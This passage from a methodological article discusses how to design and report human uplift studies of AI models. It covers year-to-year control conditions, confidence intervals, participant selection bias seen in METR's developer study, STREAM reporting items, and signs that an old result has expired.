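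The link also adds statistical uncertainty. With 100 people per group, the standard errors of the two ratios on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding, are 0.389 for the 1.4 and 0.274 for the 3.0. The synthesis method in the FDA's guidance combines them as √(0.389² + 0.274²), or 0.476, so the 95% confidence interval for the linked uplift is about 1.7 to 11. If the team could have run the dated web in year two and had got 10% again, the interval would have been about 2.2 to 7.9. With 400 people per group, the linked interval would narrow to between 2.6 and 6.7.

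None of these intervals allows for the possibility that constancy fails. A more cautious method in the guidance adds the two standard errors together, which the FDA says might be seen as an allowance for such a failure. With 100 people per group, this method would give an interval of 1.1 to 15, which would show little more than that the model helps. Each further link widens the interval, so a team in year five should try to link directly to year one rather than through every year between.

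The ordinary web is hard to save for later studies because Google generates its AI summaries live. A saved copy can include the summaries that participants saw in year one, but not the ones they would have seen for new questions. A saved set of pages with an open-weight model would be easier to reuse, since the model's file never changes. Thresholds don't need to mention this combination, because its only purpose is to let both studies include a group with the same tools.

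Repeating the tasks is also risky because the questions or answers may get online, where later controls could find them and later models could train on them. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed shared task libraries that several organisations would pay for. These would make studies much easier to compare, but the organisations would have to keep most of the tasks private and add new ones before the old ones leaked. Running old and new tasks side by side for a year would link their results, as a shared control condition does.

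### Participants who have changed

Even a study that used a perfect copy of the 2021 web would not measure exactly what a student could have done with it in 2021, because the participants have changed too. Someone who starts university at 18 in late 2026 was 14 when ChatGPT came out. She may know more biology than an earlier student because a chatbot explained it to her, or she may be worse at searching and reading papers because she has had less practice. Blocking AI during the study would not remove either effect.

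The group given the model can also change from year to year, as people learn to use AI. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that someone completely new to generative AI might gain little from it, but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use it. Another pointed out that a study measures how well people use AI now, while a company deciding on a release often needs to know how well they will use it over the next few years. A finding of little uplift can therefore go out of date even if the model stays the same.

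Some people also refuse to work without AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, had this problem when it tried to update an experiment on software developers. In the original study, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR began another experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original study. The developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one.

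This time, many more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers METR surveyed said they were withholding some tasks from the study for the same reason. One participant completed none of the tasks where METR had forbidden AI.

Returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because AI would have most helped the people and tasks missing from the study. It considers its data very weak evidence of how much the effect had grown since early 2025. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to record their hours.

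This is much like the failing case in the drug simulation. Everson-Stewart and Emerson explain that case by supposing that patients who respond well to the drugs have found one that works and no longer volunteer for trials. To see how this could affect an uplift study, suppose 60 of 100 possible participants are light users of AI and 40 are heavy users. Without AI, 10% of each would succeed. With the model, 25% of the light users and 50% of the heavy users would succeed, or 35% overall, which is 3.5 times the rate without AI. If 30 of the heavy users decline to take part because they might be put in the control group, the success rate with the model among the remaining 70 people falls to about 29%, and the ratio to 2.9. Random assignment still makes the model and control groups alike, but they no longer resemble the people the study was meant to represent. If such refusals rose every year,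 a model could seem to become less useful while its real effect stayed the same.

METR's experience is good evidence that this can happen, but not that it will happen to the same degree in biology. Novices in a laboratory aren't giving up an established way of working with AI. Biology studies also usually set the tasks, so participants can't withhold any, but they can still leave early or decline to join.

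METR's ideas for a new design include fixed tasks and shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. It has also considered assigning each developer to work either with or without AI throughout. That would reduce selection bias in the tasks, but METR expects it to worsen selection bias in the people and make the results less precise. For uplift studies, fixed tasks and better pay look most useful. Teams should also count the people who refuse and ask them why.

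Practitioners also suggest measuring participants' AI skills in advance and balancing the groups by skill. A team could add the same short search test, taken without AI, each year. If later recruits did worse on it, the team could compare people with similar scores across years. This works only while each year's sample includes enough comparable people, and by the 2030s it may be hard to find a young adult who has hardly used AI.

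Expert judgement is then the main alternative. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes asking experts for a most likely value and a range for each step of an attack, then running simulations that carry the uncertainty through to the final estimate. Experts could estimate the success rate of a 2021 novice in the same way. That would be better than treating results from a poor recreation of 2021 conditions as a measurement, but the estimate would depend on how well the experts remember what people could do before chatbots.

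### What a report should state

McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard, STREAM, asks how long people had when they took the same test as a model and what resources they could use. Its sample answer allows "unrestricted internet access, excluding AI assistance tools". Readers in late 2026 couldn't tell from this whether participants saw AI search summaries, so a report on an uplift study needs to be more specific. It should state:

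- the first and last dates of data collection
- the programs, databases and AI models each group could use, with version numbers where they exist
- the search engine, country, language, filters and type of account
- how many searches showed an AI summary, and how many controls used AI in some other way
- the exact wording and version of the threshold, the baseline it names, and any difference between that baseline and the control group
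- the participants' training and experience with AI, and how many people refused or left because of the AI rules
- the number of people and successes in every group

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* likewise asks for participants' expertise in biology and their experience with the AI system under test. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, offer a checklist for comparing people with models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares developers' recent reports with STREAM, argues that fuller disclosure would also let more experts suggest improvements.

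The practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed want to agree on standard control conditions for common kinds of study. A standard might define "AI-free web, 2027 version" as a particular search engine, filter, blocklist and set of databases. Two teams that used it could compare their results without guessing what the other had allowed. Someone would have to maintain the definition and give each revision a new number, because results would no longer be comparable if the definition changed under the same name.

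### When an old result has expired

Parts of a study go out of date at different speeds. A comparison with the current web may be useful for only months, while a comparison with a fixed date can remain useful for years if the link to that date holds.

| Sign | What is out of date | What would update it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The search engine changes the model behind its summaries, or a regular audit finds many more of them | Uplift over the current web | A new group on the ordinary web |
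| A rival releases a much better model | Any baseline that includes rival models | A new group with the rival's model |
| The group on the saved web scores clearly higher or lower than before | The link to the fixed date | Another run of the dated web |
| The tasks or their answers appear online | Future results on those tasks | New tasks, linked to the old results |
| People become better at using the model, or new software gets more out of it | A finding that the model adds little | A new group with the model |
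| The company rewrites its threshold | The verdict, though not the measurements | A fresh comparison with the new wording |

A company under pressure to release a model has a reason to decide that an old, reassuring result still applies, so before it sees a result, it should write down what would make that result expire. STREAM already asks developers to say what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong and to predict near-term performance, so these conditions would fit easily into the same report. In the linked example, the team might declare that the 2.0 expires as soon as the search engine changes its model, and that the 4.2 expires if the result for the group on the saved web changes by more than 5 points. With 100 people in each year's group, chance alone would often cause a change that large, so the team would need a bigger group or a looser limit.
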